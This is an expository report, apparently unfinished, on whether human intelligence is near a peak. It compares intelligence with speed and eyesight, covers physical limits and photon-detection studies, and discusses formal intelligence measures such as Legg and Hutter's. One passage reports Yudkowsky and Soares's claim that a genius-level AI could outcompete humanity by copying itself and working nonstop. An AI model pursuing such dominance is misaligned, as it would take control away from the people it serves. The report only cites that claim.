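# Is Human Intelligence Near a Peak? Intelligence Compared with Speed and Sight, and the Limits Set by Physics

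## The claim and its terms

Human intelligence is near a peak if nothing could think much better than the best human thinkers. Philosophers of mind discuss whether this is so, as do people who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI), because machines can far surpass people at thinking only if much better thinking is possible. Many writers who believe it is possible begin with other traits. People are not the fastest or the sharpest-sighted animals, and they have built machines that beat every animal at both speed and sight. The introductory essay *Human-level is not the limit* argues that because skyscrapers are larger than people, bulldozers are stronger and aeroplanes are faster, machines can probably exceed people at solving problems too.

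That comparison is easy to state and hard to weigh. A fuller argument reaches the same conclusion without it.

### The argument in premises

The most explicit version is AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), the work of a research group that studies how AI may develop. Its core comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains exist, so the laws of physics allow human-level intelligence.
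2. Nobody knows of a reason to think that human brains are near the limit of possible intelligence.
3. Artificial minds would have some intrinsic advantages over human minds.
4. So minds substantially more capable than human ones are very likely possible.

AI Impacts also argues that people could build such minds and, given the money at stake, probably will. Those steps need their own support, because people may be unable to make something that is physically possible. For example, the exact motion of the water at Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes was possible, because it happened, but people may never be able to reproduce it. Still, a smarter mind can be possible, and human intelligence can be below the peak, even if nobody ever builds that mind. Whether human intelligence is near a peak therefore depends on the four lines above.

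Versions of the argument go back sixty years. The statistician I. J. Good reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine far cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near what physics allows, which is close to the present form of the premise about limits.

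Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still rely on it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they cite Chapter 1's list of reasons why brains are not near the limits of physical possibility, and add that machines could get near those limits. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the first key point in one of its policy documents is that intelligence has no ceiling at the human level. The physicist Anthony Aguirre also calls human intelligence special but "by no means a limit" in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

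It is less clear how much the book's argument depends on a high ceiling. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI no smarter than a moderately gifted human genius would outcompete humanity, because it could copy itself, think faster and work around the clock. That scenario relies on the premise about advantages but barely on the premise about limits.

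AI Impacts defines human-level performance as matching people at virtually all tasks. No individual has reached that level, and for all anyone knows, a brain might have room for the skills of only one career. So when we cite existing brains as proof that human-level intelligence is possible, the proof comes from the whole human population, with the cost of each task counted as the labour of the one person who does it. This seems a fair way to count.

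The argument depends mostly on the premise about limits, which rests on an absence of evidence. That absence matters only if people have looked for the evidence, and AI Impacts concedes that it has not seen "a careful accounting" of the room for improvement. It offers examples instead. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and someone choosing lunch from a menu already gets most of the value available, though a machine could still be faster or cheaper. Go seems to leave more room for improvement.

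Chalmers argues that because evolution produced human intelligence recently, it would be surprising if the process had reached an upper bound just now. *Human-level is not the limit* adds that humans are the first generally intelligent system that worked, which is no reason to expect them to be the best design. Both points make a peak improbable even before anyone looks at the details, but neither shows how far away the peak is.

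AI Impacts lists several advantages that artificial minds have over brains. Brains evolved under pressure to save energy and to fit through a birth canal, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Engineers can copy and edit a program far more easily than a brain, and electronic parts switch and signal far faster than neurons. Much of this list concerns speed, number and endurance. Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are independent, so a mind that only runs faster is no more intelligent. Anyone who shares that assumption should discount a good part of the list.

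The conclusion also sets a fairly low standard for superhuman AI. An AI is superhuman in AI Impacts' sense if it matches people at virtually all tasks and substantially beats them at some. Chalmers uses "superintelligence" for something at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. An argument could show that AI can meet the first standard without showing that it can meet the second.

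### Three meanings of "peak"

The claim that human intelligence is near its peak could mean any of three things. The first is that the laws of physics allow nothing much better (the physical peak). The second is that no organ made of neurons, inside a skull and running on an animal's food supply, could do much better (the brain peak). The third is that much greater intelligence is possible but would benefit its owner little (the usefulness peak).

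Human intelligence could be near a peak in one sense but not in another. Human brains might be as intelligent as brains can get, even if physics allows far greater intelligence in other systems. That greater intelligence might still be of little use if the problems that matter are all either solvable by humans or unsolvable by any mind.

Chalmers, for a different purpose, similarly distinguishes an upper limit on intelligence from a local maximum (a point where greater intelligence is possible but no easy path leads to it) and from diminishing returns, where each generation of machines might improve the next by less: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Gains that keep halving add up to only about 21%, however many generations follow, so progress could stall well below the physical peak. His series concerns how much intelligence a designer can add to its successor, whereas the usefulness peak concerns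 what the added intelligence achieves in the world.

Writers on both sides use evidence about one kind of peak to argue about another. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* criticises two sceptics, Kevin Kelly and Erik Hoel, for doing this. It says they treat the trade-offs that constrain evolved organisms as constraints on intelligence in general, which would present the peak for brains as the peak physics allows.

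People who believe there is a wide margin above human intelligence can make the same mistake. The online book chapter *Plenty of Room Above Us* argues that the human level is not a natural plateau, because it reflects accidents such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. Those facts help explain where brains stopped. To conclude from them that there is room above the brain, one must also assume that some other machinery can escape these constraints and still do the same kind of thinking. The facts also have no bearing on whether the extra thinking would be useful.

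Yudkowsky and Soares do give separate evidence on the benefits of greater intelligence. They point to the Spanish conquistadors and other groups who turned modest leads in science, technology and planning into dominance. But they note that the people on each side had much the same brains. The example therefore shows that better knowledge and equipment give an advantage. It takes a further step to conclude that a better brain would do the same.

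### General intelligence and the g factor

*General intelligence* is the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. The article *General intelligence*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates this by comparing people with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a giant dam with a honeycomb inside.

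Generality comes in degrees. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare Deep Blue, a computer that could play chess and no other board game, with AlphaGo, a Go program whose underlying methods were also used to learn chess and Atari video games. Neither could fetch milk from a shop. They suggest judging generality by how much a system can learn, regardless of what it already knows, and imagine two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth learns the map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town, avoid traffic, and perhaps design the streets of another town.

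The same two writers admit that no mature formal theory of generality exists. This is a problem for every side of the dispute, because a "limit of possible intelligence" is then a limit on a quantity with no agreed measure.

Psychologists do measure something with a similar name, the *g factor*. This is the statistical tendency of people's scores on different mental tests to rise together, so that someone with a large vocabulary also tends to do well at puzzles with shapes. It describes differences between individuals. If everybody had the same abilities, the scores would not vary and no g factor would appear, even though people would be just as capable of learning new things as they are now.

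The two terms need to stay separate for another reason. *The evolution of general intelligence*, a review of animal research, finds the evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but cautions that researchers still need to validate interpreting a g factor as general intelligence. Chalmers notes a more basic doubt, the statistician Cosma Shalizi's argument that g is a statistical artefact. He also warns that abilities that correlate in people need not correlate in machines.

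### Limits, ceilings and differences in kind

A *difference in kind* is one that having more of a shared ability could not produce. A faster pocket calculator differs from a slower one only in degree. A programmable computer also does arithmetic, but it differs from a calculator in kind, because making the calculator faster would not let it run a new program.

A *physical limit* is a bound that the laws of nature set on any system, whatever it is made of. A *design limit* is a bound on one way of building something, such as an eye, a leg or a brain of neurons. The speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, is a physical limit on how fast any signal can travel, while the much lower maximum speed of signals in nerve fibres is a design limit.

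The *task ceiling* is the best result that any performer, however capable, could achieve on a given task. *Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, and a person can learn to play perfectly, so the game has no headroom. Headroom also depends on what counts as a better result. In the lunch order, the choice of dish can hardly be improved, but it may be possible to choose much faster.

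### The brain in numbers

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that process and pass on its signals. It runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. A neuron signals by firing, which means it produces a brief electrical pulse that travels to other neurons along a fibre called an axon.

Published figures for firing rate and signal speed disagree somewhat. AI Impacts, repeating numbers that trace back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts the maximum firing rate at hundreds of times per second, while Yudkowsky and Soares put it at about a hundred even for the fastest neurons. AI Impacts puts signal speed at some hundreds of metres per second, while *Plenty of Room Above Us* puts it at 75 or slower. The fastest nerve fibres in the human body carry signals at around 120 metres per second, and the thinnest at only about one. These discrepancies hardly matter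 for comparisons with electronics, because light is at least hundreds of thousands of times faster than a nerve signal on any of these figures.

The firing rate also limits how many steps a brain can take in sequence. A neuron that fires 200 times per second can fire 100 times in half a second, and *Plenty of Room Above Us* puts the maximum for any rapid computation in a brain at about a hundred sequential steps. Brains perform rapid computations by running vast numbers of operations in parallel.

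### Two replies and the order of the steps

People who doubt the wide margin mostly give one of two replies. The first is that intelligence differs in kind from traits such as speed. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and something else can always dive faster, but a creature that can learn and reason about anything may have crossed the last threshold, with only speed and memory left to improve. The second is that greater minds are possible but would not achieve much more, because the useful range of intelligence ends not far above the human level.

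This report begins with the comparison to speed and sight, which gives the claim most of its intuitive appeal. It then considers whether "more intelligent" can be measured on a scale, or with some substitute for one, which is necessary before asking whether humans crossed a final threshold. It covers the limits set by physics before the limits of brains, so that a fact about neurons isn't mistaken for a law of nature. It then turns to the usefulness peak, which depends on which tasks leave little room for improvement. The last part compares predictions about that room with the results of machines that have already passed human level at particular tasks.

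## The comparison with speed and sight

Writers who draw conclusions about intelligence from other traits rarely give numbers for those traits, though the numbers are easy to find. Every animal is far slower than physics allows, but the human eye comes very close to some of the physical limits on sight.

### Speed

A top sprinter briefly reaches about 12 metres per second, and a cheetah, the fastest land animal, reaches about 29. The jet-powered car Thrust SSC set the land speed record of 341 metres per second in 1997. The X-15 rocket plane reached about 2,020 with a pilot on board, and NASA's Parker Solar Probe, an uncrewed spacecraft that repeatedly falls past the Sun, has reached about 192,000.

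| | Speed (m/s) | Multiple of the sprinter | How many times faster light is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinter | 12 | 1 | 25 million |
| Cheetah | 29 | 2.4 | 10 million |
| Thrust SSC | 341 | 28 | 880,000 |
| X-15 | 2,020 | 170 | 150,000 |
| Parker Solar Probe | 192,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| Light | 300,000,000 | 25 million | 1 |

Light is a little over seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster than the sprinter. The cheetah closes less than half of one of them. Machines have closed about four, though the probe gets most of its speed from the Sun's gravity, much as a diving falcon gets its speed from Earth's. Going faster than the cheetah requires moving in some way other than running, as all these machines do, so a biologist who studied only legs would have had no reason to suspect how much faster things could go.

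Speed has agreed units and one upper limit, the speed of light, which applies to both cheetahs and spacecraft. We can therefore say that all animals are far from the limit without adding "for an animal of that kind".

### Sharpness of sight

Light spreads out slightly when it passes through an opening. Because of this effect, called diffraction, even a flawless lens turns a point of light into a small disc, and two points that are too close together merge into one. The smallest angle at which a lens can still separate them is roughly

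θ = 1.22 λ / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the opening. In daylight a pupil is about 3 millimetres wide, and the eye is most sensitive to green light with a wavelength of about 550 nanometres. That gives

θ = 1.22 × (550 × 10⁻⁹) / (3 × 10⁻³) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ radians,

or about 0.8 arcminutes, where an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree. Opticians call a person's vision normal if he or she can make out details one arcminute across, and many young adults do slightly better. So a healthy eye sees about as sharply as its opening allows. A pupil can open wider, but then flaws in the lens start to blur the image, and the light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye are too far apart to record much finer detail anyway.

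A telescope mirror 10 metres wide is about 3,300 times wider than the eye's pupil, so by the same formula the smallest angle it can resolve is about 3,300 times smaller. At a distance of 10 kilometres, the eye can separate two points 2.2 metres apart, and the telescope could in principle separate two points 0.7 millimetres apart. In practice the air blurs the image, so astronomers correct for this with mirrors that change shape or put the telescope in space. They can also link radio telescopes on several continents so that they work like one instrument nearly as wide as the Earth.

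The smallest angle that diffraction allows sight to resolve therefore depends on the width of the opening, and a wider opening always allows a finer angle. The eye is near the physical limit for an opening 3 millimetres wide, but a wider opening could resolve much finer detail. Anyone who says that something is near a physical limit, including the brain, has to say which design they are holding fixed. If the brain turned out to be as good as any 20-watt organ made of neurons could be, that would show that human intelligence is at the brain peak, but not whether it is near the physical peak.

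### The faintest visible light

Sight has another limit that does not depend on the size of the eye. Light arrives in indivisible units called photons, so no detector can register less than one. In the 1940s the physiologist Selig Hecht and his colleagues found that people who had adapted to the dark could report signals of only about five to seven photons. According to Scientific American's *People May Sense Single Photons*, the physicist Rebecca Holmes reported in 2015 that people could sense flashes of as few as three.

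*Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a person can see a single photon. The experimenters shone a laser into a crystal that occasionally converts one photon into a pair. When a camera detected one of the pair, they knew the other was on its way to a participant's eye. The participants were three men in their twenties, who sat in a light-proof chamber with their heads held still by bite bars, after more than half an hour in the dark. In each trial they heard two sounds about 0.8 seconds apart. Any photon came with one of the two sounds, and the men had to say which and rate their confidence from 1 to 3. Someone who saw nothing would be right half the time by guessing.

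The three men completed 30,767 trials. In 2,420 of them the camera registered exactly one photon, and the men chose correctly in 51.6% of those, about 39 more correct answers than guessing would produce. Guessing would do that well about 5.5% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. In the 242 trials where the men gave the highest confidence rating, they were right 60% of the time, which guessing would achieve about one time in a thousand.

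The effect was 1.6 percentage points, and the experiment could not have produced a large one. The companion photon reached the eye about 20% of the time, and the eye turns about 30% of the photons that reach it into a signal, so the men had something to see in about 6% of the trials. A perfect observer would get those right and guess on the rest, scoring 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 53%. Tinsley and colleagues also checked the trials in which the camera registered nothing, most of which involved no photon. The men scored close to 50% on these even when they felt confident, so they were probably not picking up some other cue.

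The result is still in dispute. Holmes, Wang and Kwiat (2017), in *Correspondence*, argued that the statistics were unsuitable and the study too small. The following year they withdrew the critique, agreeing with referees that their estimate of the highest possible score was too uncertain to overturn the finding, and called the study the best evidence so far.

Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024) posed a more serious challenge in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*. They asked five people either to notice a dim flash in darkness or to say which of two dim flashes was brighter. If the brain received a signal from every photon, noticing a flash should be the easier task. Instead, people needed a smaller difference in brightness to tell two flashes apart than to notice one at all. Recordings from primate retinas suggest this is because one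 pathway out of the retina passes on a signal only if two or more photons arrive close together, which filters out most false alarms but also lone photons. Kilpeläinen and colleagues also mention a then-unpublished repeat of the single-photon experiment, with more trials, in which people did no better than chance. Physicists at Leiden were still investigating the question in June 2025, as Vanderleek (2025) reports in *One photon in a sea of darkness*.

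However the dispute is resolved, people's sensitivity to dim light is close to the physical limit. They are at the limit if they can see a single photon, and within a factor of ten of it if they need half a dozen. Kilpeläinen and colleagues also find that people come close to the theoretical best at comparing dim flashes. By contrast, no animal comes within a factor of a million of the speed of light. Evolution sometimes brings a trait almost to a bound set by physics, so nobody can assume that it leaves a wide margin everywhere.

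This limit, though, applies only to light that has already entered the eye. A 10-metre mirror collects about two million times as much light as a fully open pupil, and a camera can add up that light for hours, so a person with a perfect retina would still miss nearly everything a telescope can find.

### Comparing champions with champions

People are mediocre runners but, as far as anyone knows, the most intelligent animals. The fact that some animals are faster than people is therefore weak evidence that anything could be much more intelligent than people.

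The better comparison is with the cheetah, which does hold the speed record among land animals. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, uses this comparison in setting out the case for superintelligence, which it then attacks. Someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have concluded that nothing could go faster. Motorcycles can, but evolution could not produce them without first producing people. By analogy, people may be able to build much smarter minds that evolution could not reach.

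The objection about mediocre runners does not apply to this version. The fastest animal runner is far from the limit of speed, and the animals with the sharpest eyes, such as eagles, are far from the limit of sharpness. The best animal was a poor guide to the limit because all the animals were variations on a few inherited designs, and the same could be true of brains.

Humanity's first place in intelligence deserves little weight for another reason. Only a fairly intelligent species can wonder whether it is near a peak, and the first species on a planet to wonder this will usually be the most intelligent one there, whether the peak is just above it or far above.

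Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, notes in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class beat people at running speed, lifting and precise cutting, but no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does physically. The Thrust SSC, for example, needs miles of flat desert and cannot climb stairs. This counts against even the improved comparison. If general intelligence means competence across many kinds of task, its closest physical counterpart is general physical ability rather than speed.

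This is a good objection to citing cars and cranes as precedents, but it is weaker as evidence of a limit. Engineers have had little reason to build a machine that does everything a body does, because separate machines are cheaper. Kelly also names no law of physics that rules out such a machine.

### How much a few traits can show

Suppose somebody draws traits at random and finds that the best animal falls far short of what is possible in each one. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next trait will also have room for improvement. If every proportion of traits with room for improvement seemed equally likely at the start, then after n such traits in a row the chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 80% after three traits and 92% after ten, so even a short list would be decent evidence about the next trait.

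Speed, strength and size come to mind because machines have far surpassed animals in them, so they are not a random sample of traits. A writer looking for such cases could find these three whether 90% of traits leave plenty of room for improvement or only 20% do, so the list doesn't help a reader decide between the two figures.

An equally selective list could support the opposite conclusion. It might include the eye's response to faint light and a few enzymes (molecules that speed up chemical reactions in living things) that work about as fast as other molecules can drift through water to reach them. One of these enzymes helps blood carry carbon dioxide. A reader who saw only these examples might conclude that evolution usually reaches the limits set by physics.

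The familiar examples also share one cause, so together they are much weaker evidence than four independent examples would be. The skyscrapers, bulldozers and aeroplanes in *Human-level is not the limit* all beat the human body largely because engineers can use more material and energy than a body can. Telescopes beat the eye mainly because they are wider.

That common cause may be the most useful part of the comparison because it makes the analogy testable. Machines beat animals at traits that improve with size and power once builders escape the limits that animals face on both. The comparison applies to thinking if thinking also improves with size and power, but not if that improvement stops at some point. Settling this requires evidence about thinking, which more examples of machines would not provide.

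AI Impacts avoids most of these problems because its premise about limits never mentions animals. Critics have to attack that premise directly.

### Finite, but how far away?

Kelly does attack it. He argues in The Technium that no physical quantity known to science is infinite. Temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so it stands to reason that intelligence is too. People tend to assume that the limit lies far above them, as they themselves are far above an ant, but he sees no evidence for this. "Why can't we be at the maximum?" he asks, or only a short distance below it. (He also denies that intelligence has a single scale, which is a separate objection.)

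Some of Kelly's examples are shaky. Cosmologists do not know whether space is finite, and although there is a coldest possible temperature, nobody has established a hottest one. He may still be right that intelligence cannot be infinite, but few of his opponents need to deny it. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* grants the point and replies that a machine with finite intelligence could still far outdo people. It also points out that Kelly's only evidence for a nearby limit is the lack of evidence for a distant one.

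Knowing that a quantity has a maximum doesn't tell us where that maximum is. Speed, which is on his own list, is finite, but its limit is the speed of light, 25 million times as fast as a sprinter can run.

Still, Kelly's challenge about evidence is fair, and it applies to both sides. AI Impacts knows of no reason to think the limit is close, and Kelly knows of no reason to think it is far. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) observes that physics already restricts any thinking machine, which cannot send a signal faster than light or know exactly when an atom will decay. He adds that intelligence may also have limits that emerge from complexity. His example of such a limit is Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. The estimate comes from the correlation between brain size and group size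 in primates. Walsh sees no reason to think people are at or close to a limit of this kind on intelligence, and little reason to think it lies far beyond them.

Walsh was arguing against runaway growth, in which machines improve themselves faster and faster, so he only had to show that a limit might prevent it. He did not argue that human intelligence is near a peak. In the same paper, he predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and he thought electronic machines would probably face much looser physical limits than brains do.

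Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that limits certainly exist but may be too remote for any machine to reach in practice. He compared this to travelling through an expanding universe, where distant regions recede faster than light, so even a traveller moving at the speed of light would never reach an edge. He also suggested that the constants of physics might change over time, but this is weak support because physicists have not confirmed any such change. He concluded that the question was open. He showed that a distant limit is possible, which Walsh had never denied, but gave no reason to think it more likely than a near one.

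### Would a limit at the human level be a coincidence?

Walsh's even-handed doubt does not imply a 50% chance that the limit is near, because "near" covers a much narrower range of possibilities than "far". For the same reason, a limit at the human level seems to many people an unlikely coincidence. *How Smart Are Humans?* describes this common argument in order to question it. The argument is that the gulf between people and other animals suggests that intelligence varies enormously, and it would be very surprising if people happened to be at the top of the range.

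How surprising it would be for human intelligence to be near the limit depends on assumptions that nobody can check. Idle Words suggests that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. If the limit lies somewhere between one and sixty thousand times the human level, and each factor of ten is equally likely, the chance that it falls within twice the human level is log 2 / log 60,000, or about 6%. If each multiple is equally likely instead, the chance drops to about 0.002%. If the range extends only to ten times the human level, the first method gives 30%. All of these figures also assume that "twice as smart" has a definite meaning.

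A second weakness of the coincidence argument is that it calculates the odds of two numbers agreeing as if they were independent, when something may have pushed one towards the other. In the eye, for example, diffraction through a 3-millimetre pupil sets a limit of 0.8 arcminutes, and human acuity is about one arcminute. That match is hardly luck, because over hundreds of millions of years animals with sharper eyes tended to do better, until the optics left little more to gain from finer detectors.

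Something similar could have happened with brains, but one reason to doubt that it puts people at the physical peak is that evolution has had far less time to use up the available room for improvement. Eyes are very old, while the human brain roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. This gives some support to Chalmers' remark that it would be surprising if the process had reached its upper bound just now.

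The other reason is that evolution pushed the eye towards the limit for its size, which a telescope could pass. If evolution has pushed the brain towards a limit in the same way, it is most likely the limit for an organ of its size, materials and food supply. That would be a brain peak, and no great coincidence. People could be at the physical peak only if a machine the size of a warehouse could not think much better than an organ weighing about 1.4 kilograms. Anyone who believes this needs to explain why extra size and power stop helping at about that point. Walsh argues against the idea that runaway growth begins at the human level on the grounds that human intelligence is nothing special. If he is right about that, it is equally hard to see why improvement should end there.

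## Whether intelligence has a single scale

Intelligence has no unit like the metre per second, so it is unclear what "twice as smart" could mean.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) distinguishes two difficulties in measuring intelligence. AI researchers do not agree on what to measure, so they cannot agree on how to rank different minds. Even if they agreed on a ranking, they would still not know what number to give each mind, so they could say which was more intelligent but not by how much. Those numbers are needed to judge how near human intelligence is to a peak.

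### Test scores

An IQ score is a rank. Test designers take the raw scores of a large group and rescale them to fit a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the American version, a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 means that about 2% of the group did better, not that the person has 30% more of anything than someone who scores 100.

The top of the IQ scale depends on how many people there are. On a perfect bell curve, about one person in eight billion would score 195 or more, so a higher score would describe almost nobody alive today. This limit has no bearing on whether a better mind is possible. The g factor has the same weakness, since it describes how people's scores on different tests vary together.

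Chalmers' warning that abilities may not go together in machines as they do in people also applies to these tests. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that a program could consist only of separate routines for common IQ questions. It might earn a respectable score and be almost useless at anything else.

### Success across many environments

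Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a fly and a program. They defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed this definition mathematically.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the tosses. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice and change the guess.

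The measure adds up an agent's success in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, meaning its rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
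- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

Suppose only two environments exist, a simple one that takes 3 bits to describe and chess, which takes 10. A chess specialist that scores 0 in the simple environment and 1 at chess gets an overall score of 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A mediocre learner that scores 0.5 in the simple environment and 0.1 at chess gets about 0.063, more than sixty times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

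The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. Legg and Hutter argue that we call 10 the intelligent answer because it follows from the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to success in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the weights determine how much a failure in one environment counts against a success in another. Still, some weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments can't all have an equal share.

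Someone who accepts the razor must still choose a programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a single short command for chess, chess would get a large weight and Deep Blue would rank much higher. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to avoid the choice.

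### Why the measure has a maximum

No agent can collect more than 1 in any environment, and the environments' weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1 overall.

The best possible score is lower than that, because some environments reward only going left on the first turn, others reward only going right, and an agent has to choose before it can know which kind it is in. The best it can do is to consider every environment that fits what it has seen so far, weight each by its simplicity, and take the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, does exactly this, so it has the highest score by construction.

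Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to find the shortest program that describes an environment. That requires knowing which of the shorter candidates will never finish running, and no general method can determine this. The maximum exists mathematically, as perfect play at noughts and crosses does, and it is higher than whatever maximum physics imposes on real machines.

### Where people fall on the scale

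Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses games to illustrate such a maximum. In a world that contained only noughts and crosses, an agent that had learned perfect play could not become more intelligent. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to trace every line of play to the end of the game and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. No computer could do this in practice, so players can keep improving but never reach perfect play. Hutter guesses that the universe may hold enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

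He then asks where people are on the full scale. "Maybe we are already near-optimal goal achievers," he writes. He doubts this but cannot rule it out. In its favour, he notes that behaviour once dismissed as irrational often turns out to make sense given what the person wanted. Against it, he observes that dogs are more intelligent than worms and people more intelligent than dogs, and says he knows of no good argument that the series ends with people.

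His doubt rests on extending that series, since nobody has measured a person's Υ. Legg and Hutter were also unsure. Much of the brain processes signals from the senses, so they thought people might do no better than some learning programs in abstract environments unlike ordinary life.

It might be possible to find out roughly by generating many small environments at random, testing people and machines in each, and weighting the results. Legg and Veness worked on a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), though they warned that building a test from the definition is not straightforward. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already tried a narrower test on people, made of letter sequences graded by complexity. An easy item is a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the next letter is g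 because two simple sequences alternate. Legg and Hutter object that this test only requires people to predict, whereas in most of life they also have to act.

The best-known formal scale of intelligence has a proven maximum but no score for people. Writers can cite it to show that intelligence is limited, but they would have to guess people's score to claim that people are near the limit or far from it.

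### Skill for a given amount of experience

Suppose two players reach the same strength at Go, one after a hundred practice games and the other after a million. Many people would call the first player more intelligent. The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition on this intuition in 2019. As Ord describes it, Chollet thinks intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently, so it should be measured as capability per unit of input, which can include training data, built-in knowledge and computing power.

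Legg and Hutter partly agree with him. An agent that learns in fewer turns usually collects more reward, so quick learners tend to score higher on their measure. But they deliberately leave out how much computation an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent than the person.

The choice of measure changes which system ranks highest. AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it needs unlimited computing, so it would have the lowest score on any measure that divides capability by computing. People would do much better on a measure that divides capability by energy than on one that ignores energy, because their brains run on 20 watts. Two writers who use different measures could therefore agree on every fact about brains and machines and still disagree about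 whether people are near a peak.

### How the choice of numbers changes the gap

Suppose everyone did agree on a ranking. Chess shows why that would not be enough, because players have a ranking that nobody disputes. Their Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, convert a lead in points into odds of winning:

odds = 10^(lead / 400) to 1

A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 750 gives 10^1.875, or about 75 to 1. The last column below counts a draw as half a win.

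| Lead in rating points | Odds | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 750 | 75 to 1 | 98.7% |
| 1,500 | 5,600 to 1 | 99.98% |

A program rated 3,550 has odds of 75 to 1 of beating a player rated 2,800. Its rating is 27% higher, but that percentage is meaningless, because adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would shrink it to 20% without changing a single result. If the program gained another 750 rating points, its odds would multiply by 75 again, but its share of the points scored against the same player would rise by only about one percentage point. Whether the program seems to have made enormous progress or to have already been near the top therefore depends on whether we measure it by odds or by share of points.

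Ord makes the same point about progress over time. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so on that measure the programs have improved exponentially. He thinks it is unsettled which description is better.

Some changes of scale can give a limit to a quantity that has none, although taking a logarithm cannot. Ord compares a machine's reliability, the percentage of tasks it gets right, with the average time it runs between mistakes. At 90% reliability it makes one mistake in ten tasks, at 99% one in a hundred, and at 99.9% one in a thousand. As reliability approaches 100%, the time between mistakes grows without limit, although both scales measure the same machine doing the same work.

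Hutter applies this arithmetic to intelligence. If I is an intelligence score with a maximum of 1, then 1/(1 − I) has no maximum. A mind that scores 0.9 on the first scale is within 10% of the top, but the same mind scores 10 on the second scale, which has no upper limit. He thinks the scale with a maximum is more natural, since a rise of 0.001 seems a small gain wherever it occurs. But he notes that among very advanced minds a tiny lead might decide which surv
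ives, much as a split second decides a race.

Restating a claim about the peak on a different scale that keeps the same order, such as a logarithm or a percentage of the maximum, can show whether the claim depends on the choice of scale. It does if "slightly below the limit" becomes "far below the limit". Differences that matter in their own right, such as games won, patients cured or hours saved, avoid this problem, but each applies to only one kind of task.

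### Kelly's many dimensions

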